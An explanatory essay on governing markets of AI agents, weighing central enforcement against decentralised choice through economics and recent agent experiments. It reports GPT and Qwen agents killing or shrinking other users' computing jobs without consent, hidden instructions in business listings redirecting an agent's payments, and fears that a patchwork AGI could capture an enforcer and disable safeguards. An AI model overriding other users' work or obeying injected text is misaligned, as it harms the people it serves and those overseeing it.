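# Central oversight and decentralised markets in the governance of multi-agent AI systems

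## What is centralised, what is decentralised, and why the two conflict

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that plans and takes actions on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents with different principals form an agent market when they buy, sell, hire or bargain with one another. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) expect agents to transform digital markets by greatly reducing the cost of searching, negotiating and paying. Anyone who wants such a market to be safe has to decide how much power a single body should have over the traders.

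A traveller might ask her travel agent program to arrange four nights in Lisbon for under 900 euros. The program hires a second firm's booking agent to find a room and negotiate the rate, and a third firm's payment agent to hold the money until the hotel confirms. The traveller wants a good room at a low price, the booking firm wants its commission, and the payment firm wants its fee and no disputes.

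The booking agent may invent a confirmation, or it may be an agent that cheated last month and has since changed its name. Rival booking agents may all gradually come to charge the same high commission. A hotel's web page may contain hidden text that instructs visiting agents to pay for a suite. A manager could investigate and dismiss the culprit inside one company, but nobody has that authority between companies unless the participants or a government give it to someone.

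### Who chooses, and who makes the rules

People who argue about whether agent markets should be "decentralised" often use the word for two different things, and a market can have either without the other. Some mean decentralised choice, where each participant decides what to trade, with whom and at what price. Others mean decentralised authority, where several bodies or the participants themselves share the power to make and enforce rules.

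Stock exchanges combine free choice with strong central authority. The New York Stock Exchange doesn't tell brokers which shares to buy, but its rules allow it to expel a member, suspend it or limit its activities after notice and a hearing. The exchange in turn answers to the federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and files its rule changes with it, according to NYSE's *Rules and Disciplinary Actions*. *Title 15* of the United States Code requires an exchange to have rules that prevent fraud and manipulation and also perfect "a free and open market", so Congress evidently saw no contradiction between these aims.

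Craig Pirrong argues in *Exchanges* that price competition on an exchange is intense but takes place under many deliberately chosen rules. The Chicago Board of Trade had to begin by defining a bushel. Its earliest rules, from 1867, covered the deposits that traders put up as security for their contracts. When the Board suspended a firm that had failed to honour its contracts, it also shut the firm out of the market by forbidding the remaining members to trade with it.

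Pirrong describes two limits to the Board's authority that bear directly on agent markets. In the 1860s the Board tried to make the operators of grain warehouses grade grain honestly and disclose what they had in store. Its only sanction was expulsion, and the warehousemen earned more from their abuses than membership was worth. The Board gave up and went to the Illinois legislature, which regulated the warehouses. Exchanges also failed, for well over a century, to eliminate "corners", in which one trader builds up the right to demand more grain than sellers can readily deliver and then dictates the price. To break a corner, an exchange would have had to rewrite contracts after the fact. Members feared that it would use this power to favour influential traders, so they chose to tolerate corners.

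A central rule-maker need not be a government. According to a history from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, officials in seventeenth-century Amsterdam, eighteenth-century London and nineteenth-century New York declined to enforce whole classes of share contracts, but trading thrived under brokers' own rules. Private rules can still concentrate power, because a brokers' club that decides who may trade is a central enforcer for everyone who needs to trade there.

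Choice can also be centralised. In the 1980s the headquarters of the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) quotes the company's co-founder, who said the manager's job was to execute the plan and "not to plan". In an agent market run this way, one program would assign travellers to rooms. Under decentralised choice, the traveller's agent may hire any booking agent on any terms the two accept, whether or not one registry admits booking agents or one body can shut them down.

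### Hayek's argument for decentralised choice

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Friedrich Hayek, 1945) makes the classic economic case for leaving choices to the participants. Hayek argued that no single mind has all the relevant facts, including everyone's preferences and all the available means. If one did, finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic. A panel of experts might have the scientific knowledge, but much of what matters is knowledge of a particular time and place, such as an idle machine, a surplus stock, or a cargo ship about to sail half empty. Such facts change constantly. They are also hard to collect, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" must make the decision.

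That leaves the person on the spot ignorant of what is happening everywhere else, but prices carry just enough information for each person to move in the right direction without anyone issuing an order. If tin becomes scarce, for example, its users see the price rise and use less of it, while others turn to substitutes, which then become more expensive too. Hardly any of these people know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin, and they do not need to.

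In the Lisbon booking, the booking agent may have learned an hour ago that a guesthouse had a cancellation. The traveller's agent knows that she would give up a sea view for a short walk to the station. No central database holds both facts, but a quoted price lets a single decision reflect both.

Hayek's argument concerns who should make choices. It does not settle who should enforce a bargain once two agents have struck it, so using it to reject any central enforcer goes too far. A central enforcer does, however, face a similar lack of local knowledge. If a hotel room is offered at 60 per cent off, the offer may be fraudulent or the hotel may be filling its last beds, and people close to the trade are more likely to know which.

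### Whether AI weakens the argument

In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu considered whether a machine that can absorb data on an enormous scale could plan better than a market. He found this a superficial challenge to Hayek, because the knowledge Hayek had in mind never enters the data. He also argued that correct calculation would not make concentrated power safe. In the early 1930s Stalin had the information he needed, and he used it to extract grain from Ukraine while five million people died of famine. Acemoglu worried more that markets would cease to be decentralised, because a few very large companies build the models from which everyone draws information. Keeping choices dispersed might then require regulation, which Hayek's readers have usually resisted.

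Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the challenge from planning is more serious, and they give it a mathematical form. Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, each of whom puts in effort that no contract can fully specify. Owning an asset strengthens the owner's incentive to invest, since the owner can fall back on it if the partnership breaks down. Two numbers decide who should own the assets. The first, λ, is the factor by which the return on a manager's effort rises when headquarters directs all the assets together. The second, α, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the return from working with headquarters a manager could earn alone. With two managers, central ownership is certain to produce more if

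λ > 1 + 3α.

Hayek's point limits the case for central ownership. If a manager cannot pass on her local knowledge, headquarters gains nothing by holding her equipment without her, so the benefit of joint direction disappears and the managers should own the assets. AI removes this limit to the extent that it turns such knowledge into records that headquarters can copy.

A further obstacle to central control is attention. If there are N managers and headquarters can process the affairs of only K of them, the condition for central ownership becomes

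λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten managers and an α of 0.3, if headquarters can keep track of only two managers, joint direction must multiply returns almost sevenfold before central ownership is sure to do better. If it can keep track of all ten, the factor falls to about 1.4. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K, and so to favour larger firms and less local discretion. They accept that rare cases, delays in communication and people's wish to keep certain decisions in human hands will preserve some local choice.

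In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply, Avi Goldfarb points out that knowledge can also move from headquarters to the local branch. Headquarters often holds the tacit skill, for instance in marketing or supply chains, while the branch works from a manual. A restaurant owner with an AI system that forecasts demand may no longer need the franchise. Goldfarb also observes that coordination can improve without centralising decisions. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify provide small sellers with logistics, payments and analytics, and the sellers still make the business decisions.

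Few direct tests exist, and their results conflict. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) reports that a computational planner beat a simulated market, but warns that the design favoured the planner. Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek* describes a trial in which having a frontier model manage other models cost four times as much as letting them compete and produced worse results.

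Agent markets also differ from the Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model in a way that favours decentralised choice. In the model, the parties share a joint surplus under a common headquarters, but the traveller and the hotel have no such headquarters. The traveller's agent knows the most she would pay. AI may make that fact easy to record and transmit, but she has good reason to keep it from a planner who also serves the hotel. The case for letting agents choose for their principals is therefore stronger than the purely informational version of Hayek's argument, because it rests on conflicting interests as well as dispersed facts.

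Agreements still need enforcement even when bargaining costs little. Sébastien Krier, whose *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* is among the field's most enthusiastic cases for decentralised choice, builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining cost little enough. In one of Krier's examples, the agent of a family whose child has asthma posts a price for driving a diesel truck down their street, and the truck's agent either pays or takes another route. If the trucking company then refuses to pay, Krier wants a court to make it. He would move the state from "central planner" to "framework guarantor", and would also leave it responsible for absolute prohibitions on harms that cannot be priced, such as a man-made pandemic. The economics blog Knowledge Problem adds that when agents lower some costs of trading, the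 costs of specifying, monitoring and assigning liability become the main constraint. On both accounts, people rely more on whoever enforces the rules when they can choose more freely.

### Sandbox economies and their boundaries

Krier works at Google DeepMind, where researchers published two proposals on agent markets in 2025. The September paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), is mainly about choice. It defines a sandbox economy as a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another, and classifies such economies by origin and permeability. A sandbox economy may emerge by itself as people adopt agents, or somebody may build it intentionally. Its permeability is the extent to which events inside it can affect the outside economy and vice versa.

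At one corner of this scheme is a sealed market that researchers build for experiments. At the opposite corner is an unplanned economy with no boundary, where agents simply take part in the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues believe that current trends lead towards this unplanned, open economy. They want designers to intervene, because in a permeable economy a crash among agents can spread to people who never used one. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices in which automated trading probably played the main part. Sealing the economy completely is not a good solution either, because its agents could not do tasks that affect the outside world, such as booking a hotel room.

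The sandbox's permeability depends on the combined choices of many institutions. If one bank refuses to let agents move money out, the refusal achieves little when other banks allow it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore treat the boundary as a collective action problem. This is an argument for some shared authority, even though they intend trading inside the sandbox to be free.

One of their scenarios resembles the Lisbon booking. Two personal assistants try to reserve the same holiday accommodation through a third agent. Each bids according to how much its user cares about the beach, a gym or public transport. The assistant that gives way receives virtual currency, which it can spend later on something its user wants more. No planner ranks the two holidays. Tomašev and colleagues prefer markets here because the preferences of a large population would overwhelm any single point of coordination.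 They add that markets do not stand "in opposition to centralized oversight", and that designers can combine the two at different scales. That is true of a stock exchange, but it doesn't settle how strong the overseer of an agent market should be.

### General intelligence from a network of agents

That overseer's work matters more if the December paper is right about how artificial general intelligence (AGI) may arise. AGI usually means a single system able to perform any task that people routinely perform. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that it may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents, none of them general, whose combined skills amount to general intelligence. In the paper's example, a group of agents can produce a financial report that no member could produce alone. One agent divides up the work, a second searches for news and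 company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth writes code to analyse the trend. Shared protocols that let agents find and hire one another make such combinations easier, and the overall result can emerge without anyone intending it.

Part of the case for the patchwork hypothesis rests on the uneven skills of individual models in 2025, which could solve hard problems and then fail at easy ones. That argument is weaker now that single models have become much more capable. The argument from cost holds up better. A frontier model is more expensive than most tasks warrant, so buyers will keep hiring cheaper specialists even when one model could do everything. However, this is a reason to expect dense trade among agents, which is not enough on its own to create a capable network. The hypothesis remains a conjecture about what enough trade would produce.

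If it is right, testing each agent before release will not be sufficient, because the dangerous ability belongs to the group. Tomašev and colleagues accordingly propose four layers of defence:

- market design, meaning the rules, incentives and boundaries within which agents trade;
- baseline agent safety, a minimum standard that each agent must meet before entry and for as long as it takes part;
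- monitoring and oversight, to catch harmful group behaviour that the rules did not foresee;
- regulatory mechanisms outside the market, such as legal liability, insurance and international agreements.

They expect every layer to fail sometimes, and rely on the layers failing for different reasons. Suppose each of the four layers misses one harmful act in ten. If the misses are independent, one harmful act in ten thousand gets past all four, but if the layers all miss the same acts, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single layer.

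### The conflict

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their framework needs "some degree of centralised enforcement infrastructure". They warn, however, that too much centralisation creates a new risk, capture, in which the enforcer comes under the control of those it should govern or of another party with its own ends. They name powerful human interests and the patchwork AGI itself as possible captors. Whoever took control could disable the safeguards, bypass them or turn them against other participants.

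The Chicago traders had the same fear, but more is at risk here. A captured exchange could cheat some of its members, while a captured enforcer that admits every booking agent, reads every transaction and can freeze any account could decide which firms do business at all. Capture would also invalidate the calculation for the four layers if they depend on the same directory of agents and the same transaction records, because a party that controls those can make all the layers fail together.

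Spreading authority widely also causes problems. The traveller's agent can refuse to hire a booking agent that cheated her, but it cannot stop that agent from cheating someone else. No single trader can see that a dozen supposed rivals charge identical commissions. The warehousemen defied an enforcer that had too little power over them, and an agent that profits from cheating could do the same.

Tomašev and colleagues describe this as a fundamental tension and respond with a single sentence calling for robust social and technical solutions that keep the governors accountable and incorruptible. Elsewhere in the paper they describe parts of such a solution. They want several independent bodies with power to investigate and intervene, and they suggest that licensed private auditors could compete to certify compliance. They do not work out which body should prevail when two disagree, or who could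 remove a corrupt one. They also doubt, earlier in the paper, whether centralised oversight is possible where responsibility is spread across very many agents, and they concede at the end that many of their measures still need to be developed.

"Enforcement infrastructure" covers several separate jobs, and a market could centralise some of them while leaving others to the traders or to rival bodies. In the Lisbon booking, a centre might have to do any of the following:

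- identify agents, so that a booking agent which cheats cannot come back under a new name;
- watch trades across many principals, since each traveller sees only her own;
- penalise the booking firm, by taking its money or suspending it, when its agent breaks the rules;
- put a price on harm to outsiders, for example when thousands of agents flood a small hotel with requests for quotes;
- halt trading when a fault spreads faster than people can react;
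- change the rules, which includes deciding who may do any of the above.

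## How well agents acting for different people coordinate without a centre

A group of honest agents can still do badly overall, because each serves its own principal rather than the group. Game theorists measure this loss with the price of anarchy, which is the total cost when each participant chooses for itself, divided by the lowest possible total cost. A ratio of 1 means that a central planner could not reduce the total cost.

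The textbook example comes from the economist Arthur Pigou. Two roads join the same towns. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them do. Since the narrow road never takes longer than an hour, no driver can lose by choosing it. All of them do, and each spends an hour on the way. The average time for any split is

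(1 − x) × 1 + x × x

and a planner who wanted to minimise it would send half the drivers each way. Half would then take an hour and the others half an hour, an average of 3/4. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. In 2002 Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that no road network does worse than this as long as delays grow in a straight line with traffic.

A toll on the narrow road worth half an hour of a driver's time produces the planner's split. With half the drivers on that road, time and toll add up to one hour, so nobody wants to switch. But someone must know the roads well enough to set the toll and have the power to collect it. The drivers are no better off than before until someone returns the money, because each still gives up an hour's worth of time and money.

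### Agents that react alike

Pigou's drivers at least reach a stable outcome, since each takes the best road available given what the others do. AI agents may not. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents choose between two identical roads every day. All 50 ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. Travel time rose with traffic, from 20 minutes on an empty road to 100 minutes if everyone used it. If the agents split evenly, each trip took 60 minutes and nobody could gain by switching. The price of anarchy in this game is therefore 1, and selfish drivers should not need a toll or a planner.

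Trip times depended on a message that all the agents received each morning. Without any message, almost every agent changed roads daily, so the crowd moved back and forth and trips averaged 96 minutes. A report of yesterday's travel times brought the average down to 71, and a tip naming the less crowded road brought it to 64. When the tip included a one-sentence warning that many drivers would see it and might crowd the recommended road, about 96 per cent of the agents stayed on the other road, and trips averaged 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone, but few ever did, even in runs extended to 100 rounds.

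That is a loss of almost 1.6 to 1, worse than Pigou's 4/3, in a game where selfishness alone adds no travel time. The loss came from agents making similar choices. When only 5 agents in a group of 20 received the warning and the rest saw yesterday's times, trips averaged 65 minutes, compared with 71 when nobody received it and 95 when everyone did. Groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes with or without the warning. Some people habitually followed it and others habitually went against it, which may be why the roads stayed balanced.

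In mixed groups, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the people averaged 44 minutes of travel and the agents 80. These travel times come from a game, but they suggest that a principal could get worse results when their agent enters a market full of near-copies of itself.

The effect varied widely between models. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 mini did better when it could reason before answering. But newer models are not reliably safer. Agents running GPT-6 Luna at its default reasoning setting crowded onto one road even without the warning.

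Agents can also all avoid a resource that has spare capacity. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports a second experiment, in which 16 agents each had one job and a choice of two servers. Server B could finish two jobs per round. Server A had failed and then recovered, with room for six jobs per round, but the shared status report ran two rounds late and still listed it as down. In a controlled version with two models, the agents never chose server A in 1,152 opportunities when their instructions didn't mention recovery. In one set of full runs, adding a 69-word explanation that server A could recover cut GPT-6 Luna's missed deadlines from 61 per cent to 7 per cent.

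The researchers then showed the last nine agents a true record of a job that had just succeeded at A. A had six places for the nine agents, and sending seven requests to A and two to B would have finished eight jobs. Four of the five models tested sent nearly every request to A, finished about six jobs and left B idle. An agent that went to B would have been certain of a place.

Each agent had acted sensibly on correct evidence, but identical agents with identical evidence made identical choices. To test this explanation, the researchers put a number in each agent's prompt without saying what it was for:

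| Model | Jobs finished with no number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

The share of requests going to server A was almost the same whether agents had common or different numbers. The gain came from agents within a group no longer choosing the same server at the same time. Claude Haiku 5.5 agents did not use their numbers and kept crowding server A. They spread out only when an explicit rule tied numbers to servers. Telling Haiku and Luna that nine agents were competing did not end the crowding either.

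Some of the benefit people expect from a central coordinator therefore comes simply from variety, which random numbers or a mixture of models might supply without a coordinator. But if each of the nine agents chooses independently, they can expect to finish at most 7.40 of the eight jobs, which happens when each picks A about three times in four. To finish all eight reliably, the agents need assigned places or another round to correct themselves. Ezaki and colleagues suggest a coordinating AI that sees all the pending jobs, but they have not tested one.

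### One coordinator compared with one agent per user

The agents on the roads and servers all wanted the same thing and could not talk. Most people who share a resource want different things from it, and their agents can send messages. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a coordinator, meaning one agent that serves every user, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. They tested up to five frontier models in each of four settings, with 77 scenarios in all:

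- a token budget, in which 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight allowance of AI computing that is too small for all their jobs;
- a merge queue, in which four programmers each want a correction added to shared software before a release;
- a clinic with a full calendar, in which the agent of an urgent patient has to displace a routine appointment and see that the displaced patient gets another;
- a group order or booking, in which one person makes a specific request, such as eating early because of a medicine, and the final order may or may not honour it.

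The team did worse in every setting. The table gives results for two Claude models when the team's agents could message one another. The figures for the first two settings are shares of the best achievable value, and those for the clinic are the share of cases in which both patients got suitable appointments.

| Setting | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
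|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, each patient's facts given in one call | 83% | 71% | 89% | 85% |
| Clinic, facts scattered over several calls | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

The clinic gap was widest for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, whose coordinator succeeded in 93 per cent of the scattered cases and whose team succeeded in 57 per cent. In the group bookings, coordinators honoured the special request about twice as often as teams did.

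Without messages, teams did very badly in two settings. Their score on the token budget fell to 7 per cent for Opus 5 and 2 per cent for Sonnet 5, and they rarely honoured the special request in group bookings. In the clinic, however, teams without messages did as well as teams with them, or better, for four of the five models. The clinic's agents could all read shared patient notes and the calendar, so they had another way to share information.

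The teams failed for different reasons. On the token budget, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. Lack of information was seldom the cause, since in 80 per cent of the scattered cases that Opus 5 missed, some agent had every relevant fact by the end. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases it committed before reading the message.

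GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, as judged by another model, while Opus 5 never did so. Runs with these takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them. A measure that adds up everyone's results can therefore reward an agent for overriding another agent's user, and a planner who maximised that measure might do the same.

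These results are good evidence that today's agents coordinate poorly when nobody tells them how. They are weaker evidence for putting one agent in charge of a market, because the coordinator could read every user's truthfully stated wishes, an advantage it would lose among strangers. A researcher who knew the coordinator ranked jobs by urgency would have good reason to exaggerate how urgent their own jobs were. The coordinator's scores are best read as what central choice can achieve when nobody has an incentive to lie.

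The team members also lacked prices, the main tool of a market. They could argue by message about whose job mattered more when sharing the token budget, but one researcher could not buy another's share.

Several of the remedies that worked kept a separate agent for each user. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, to act on facts learned from other callers, and to book before ending the call. The Opus 5 team's score across all the scenarios rose from 71 to 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for its coordinator. In the merge queue, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's order of priority also did better than their coordinator. In the group bookings, giving one lead agent sole control of the checkout did not help, but a rule in the booking software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages did.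 With that rule, Opus 5 succeeded in 73 per cent of the runs it had previously failed, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers reran them without changes.

Teams did improve on the token budget when the researchers added a leader, an agent with no jobs of its own that directed the others. Teams of four and eight beat the coordinator if the leader had instructions to rank jobs by value. The leader and the clinic's rules both determined whose needs came first. Separate agents could carry out that decision once somebody had made it, but in a market of rivals the difficulty is getting them to accept it.

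### Responsibility that nobody holds

Agents that share a goal sometimes still fail to act for one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told that it should catch 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost under 1,000 dollars a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept.

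With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from how capable the model is, or even from the same team's record on another task.

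The researchers attributed much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to repair it. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after accounting for these behaviours. For the news recommender, the same explanation accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

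Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help. Making one programmer the safety lead, with power to change any file, raised the sepsis score by 26 points on average. A safety document from the manager added 15 points by itself, apparently because it made the agents more cautious, and the two together added 32. In separate consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead brought teams of Claude Opus 4.1 above the single-agent level on a test of ethical conduct.

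All the models came from Anthropic and every team had one owner, which affects how the finding applies to markets. The safety lead worked because its colleagues were building one product and it could rewrite their parts. A travel agent program that notices a fault in a payment firm's agent cannot rewrite that agent, and its principal might not want it to spend time on the problem. If agents neglect shared problems inside a team that wants the same result, they are unlikely to be more attentive when they have separate owners.

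### What agents achieve by trading

Experiments in which agents can make deals give a better account of decentralised choice. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for an order. Each customer wanted certain items and certain amenities, such as outdoor seating. An order was worth twice the usual price of the items if it met all the requirements, and nothing otherwise. The customer's gain was that value minus the price paid.

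The researchers compared the total gain with what simple rules would have achieved. When the agents found businesses through an ordinary keyword search, the leading commercial models did better than either choosing at random among businesses with the right menu or always choosing the cheapest of them. The agents found out about amenities by asking, as supporters of decentralised trade would expect. When the market gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total.

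That last result depended on a kind of centre, a shared directory that searched for restaurants without making mistakes. Customers still chose freely where to go, but the quality of the directory accounted for most of the difference between a mediocre outcome and a nearly ideal one.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. They also tended to accept the first offer they received, which won between 60 and 100 per cent of the time when the competing businesses were identical. A business in such a market would earn more by replying quickly than by improving its service. Some models were also easy to manipulate. Hidden instructions in a business's description could redirect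 all of GPT-4o's payments, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every attempt.

Much stronger models have replaced all of these, so the exact figures are weak evidence about agents in late 2026. The preference for early offers is worth testing again, because it appeared in every model and because prices guide a market only if buyers compare them.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this kind of coordination with real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received a budget of 100 dollars. Their agents then haggled for a week on the company's chat system without consulting them and without a central planner to match buyers with sellers. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, and the employees afterwards exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls. Participants rated the deals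 as fair on the whole, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

The company also ran three simulated versions of the market alongside the real one. In two of them, a coin toss decided whether Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 represented each person. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got 2.68 dollars more on average, and an Opus buyer paid 2.45 dollars less, in a market where the median price was 12 dollars. The same broken folding bicycle sold for 65 dollars with Opus and 38 with Haiku. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

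Participants rated the fairness of deals by the two models almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. As Baronchelli points out in *Who governs the swarm?* (2026), the people with the weaker agent could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got. This weakens the common argument that agent markets can be left alone because customers will abandon a bad agent for a better one. Customers can do so only if somebody compares results across many principals.

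The participants were also volunteers and colleagues who would meet to hand over the goods, and their employer backed the payments. The experiment shows that agents can find good deals, but it provides very little evidence about whether strangers' agents would honour them.

Rules meant to make trade orderly can also hinder it. A 2026 article in Harvard Business Review describes a simulation in which agents representing pairs of companies explored doing business together. The researchers varied how much the companies disclosed, how much authority the agents had, whether they could see one another's reputations, and how strictly a protocol prescribed their exchanges. Disclosure helped at every stage. Visible reputations encouraged agents to enter talks, and authority helped them commit at the end. The strict protocol reduced progress in the early and middle stages.

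The article reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so it doesn't show how much a protocol reduces trade. Strict instructions helped the failing team recover in the clinic, probably because the designers knew the right outcome, a same-day appointment, and could write it down. Two companies exploring a deal don't yet know what they want from each other, and a fixed script leaves them less room to find out.

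### Bargaining in place of regulation

If agents can bargain this easily, they might replace some government regulation. The usual case for regulation is that people harm third parties without paying for it, and that the victims are too many and too scattered to negotiate. Krier, following Coase, argues that agents remove this barrier to negotiation. The agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for accepting a factory's emissions. He would also let taxis pay a varying fee to cut through a London neighbourhood that now bans traffic at certain hours, with emergencies going through free. Charging a fee can separate trivial trips from essential ones, which a regulator has to treat alike.

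Pigou's roads show how this would work. Suppose 100 drivers crowd the narrow road and all have a right to use it. If 50 move to the wide road, they lose nothing, and the other 50 save half an hour each. Each driver who stays could pay one who leaves the money equivalent of a quarter of an hour. Counting the payments as time, every driver's trip would then amount to 45 minutes, which is the average a planner would achieve at the optimum, without any authority setting a toll.

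The bargain assumes that somebody has already decided who owns what. If the narrow road has a private owner, the owner earns most by charging a toll worth half an hour of a driver's time. Traffic splits in the same way, but the owner keeps the whole gain, and each driver's time and toll again add up to the equivalent of one hour. Krier accepts the point and calls the first allocation of rights a constitutional choice. He adds that it affects more than who gets rich, since a poor farmer who needs cash may sell the right to clean air cheaply. He would start from the rights courts already recognise and leave changes to democratic politics.

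Easy bargaining also doesn't ensure that people keep their agreements. A driver who has been paid to leave the narrow road finds it half empty the next morning and would save half an hour by going back. A driver who stays would prefer that the other 49 pay. For agreements too small to justify a lawsuit, Krier proposes reputation systems and automatic escrow, in which a neutral party holds the money until both sides have performed. Both require someone to verify which road a car took, and a reputation system is useless if drivers can discard their reputations.

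Some people will also hold out for more than their consent is worth. If a developer needs every homeowner on a street to agree, each has a reason to demand an absurd price. Krier proposes a bargaining club, in which homeowners privately enter the least they would accept and software turns the entries into a single offer. He argues that exaggerating would only risk killing the deal, because everyone receives the same payment. But if the common payment has to satisfy the homeowner with the highest figure, she can increase it by exaggerating. Krier would discourage this by taxing people on the values they claim, which again requires an authority with the power to assess and collect.

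Another difficulty is that some people will have better agents than others. Krier expects good agents to become as common as good phones, and suggests public vouchers for people who cannot afford one in the meantime. Project Deal gives some reason to take vouchers seriously, because a modest difference between two models from the same company noticeably changed prices, and the people who got worse deals did not complain.

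Bargaining also fails to address outcomes that arise from many deals together. A principal is bound by the deals she authorises her agent to make, but Baronchelli argues that when thousands of agents deal with one another, they settle on going prices and standard terms that no principal approved. A guesthouse that loses its bookings because agents have come to favour instant replies has no contract to enforce and no one to negotiate with.

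## Identity, reputation and entry to the market

Fines, bans and bad reviews depend on being able to tell one agent from another. If the booking agent in the Lisbon example takes the traveller's 900 euros and books nothing, a bad review or a suspension achieves little when the agent's owner can quickly register the same program under a new name.

The owner can also use many names at once, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. The owner can invent fifty customers to praise the booking agent, and five rivals to quote high prices so that the agent's price looks low. A limit on how many requests each agent may send barely restricts an owner with a thousand agents.

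People were escaping bad reputations by moving to new communities long before AI agents existed. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and after that group expelled her too, she joined another.

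### Why strangers cannot prove that they are distinct

John Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), asked whether a network could rule out fake identities without a central authority. In his model, computers start with no information about one another and can get it only through messages. Each computer can create a cryptographic key that nobody else can forge, and use it to prove that it is the same computer that sent earlier messages. But keys cannot prove that two correspondents are different computers, because one computer can create as many keys as it likes. Douceur otherwise assumed unusually favourable conditions, including that every message arrives and nobody can jam the channel.

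Without an authority, a participant can test newcomers itself or rely on the word of others it has already accepted. A test has to set a task that one computer could not complete twice in the time allowed, such as solving a hard puzzle within a minute. The weakest honest participant must be able to pass, so if that participant has an ordinary laptop, a cheater with 500 times as much computing power can present 500 identities. The tests must also take place at the same time. Otherwise the cheater can reuse the same computer for one test after another and create unlimited identities.

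Vouching has similar weaknesses. If q accepted participants can admit a newcomer by vouching for it, then q cheaters can admit any number of invented participants. Even a lone cheater with one cheap computer can get several identities admitted if the honest participants run their tests at different times. For example, if there are 100 honest participants and a newcomer needs ten of them to vouch for it, the cheater can divide them into ten groups of ten and present a different identity to each group, and all ten identities will be admitted.

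Without an authority, a network's participants would therefore need to have nearly equal resources, all test one another at the same time, and accept an identity only if more participants vouch for it than there are cheaters. Douceur concluded that no large system could meet these conditions. Agent markets are especially far from having equal resources, since some owners have a laptop and others have data centres.

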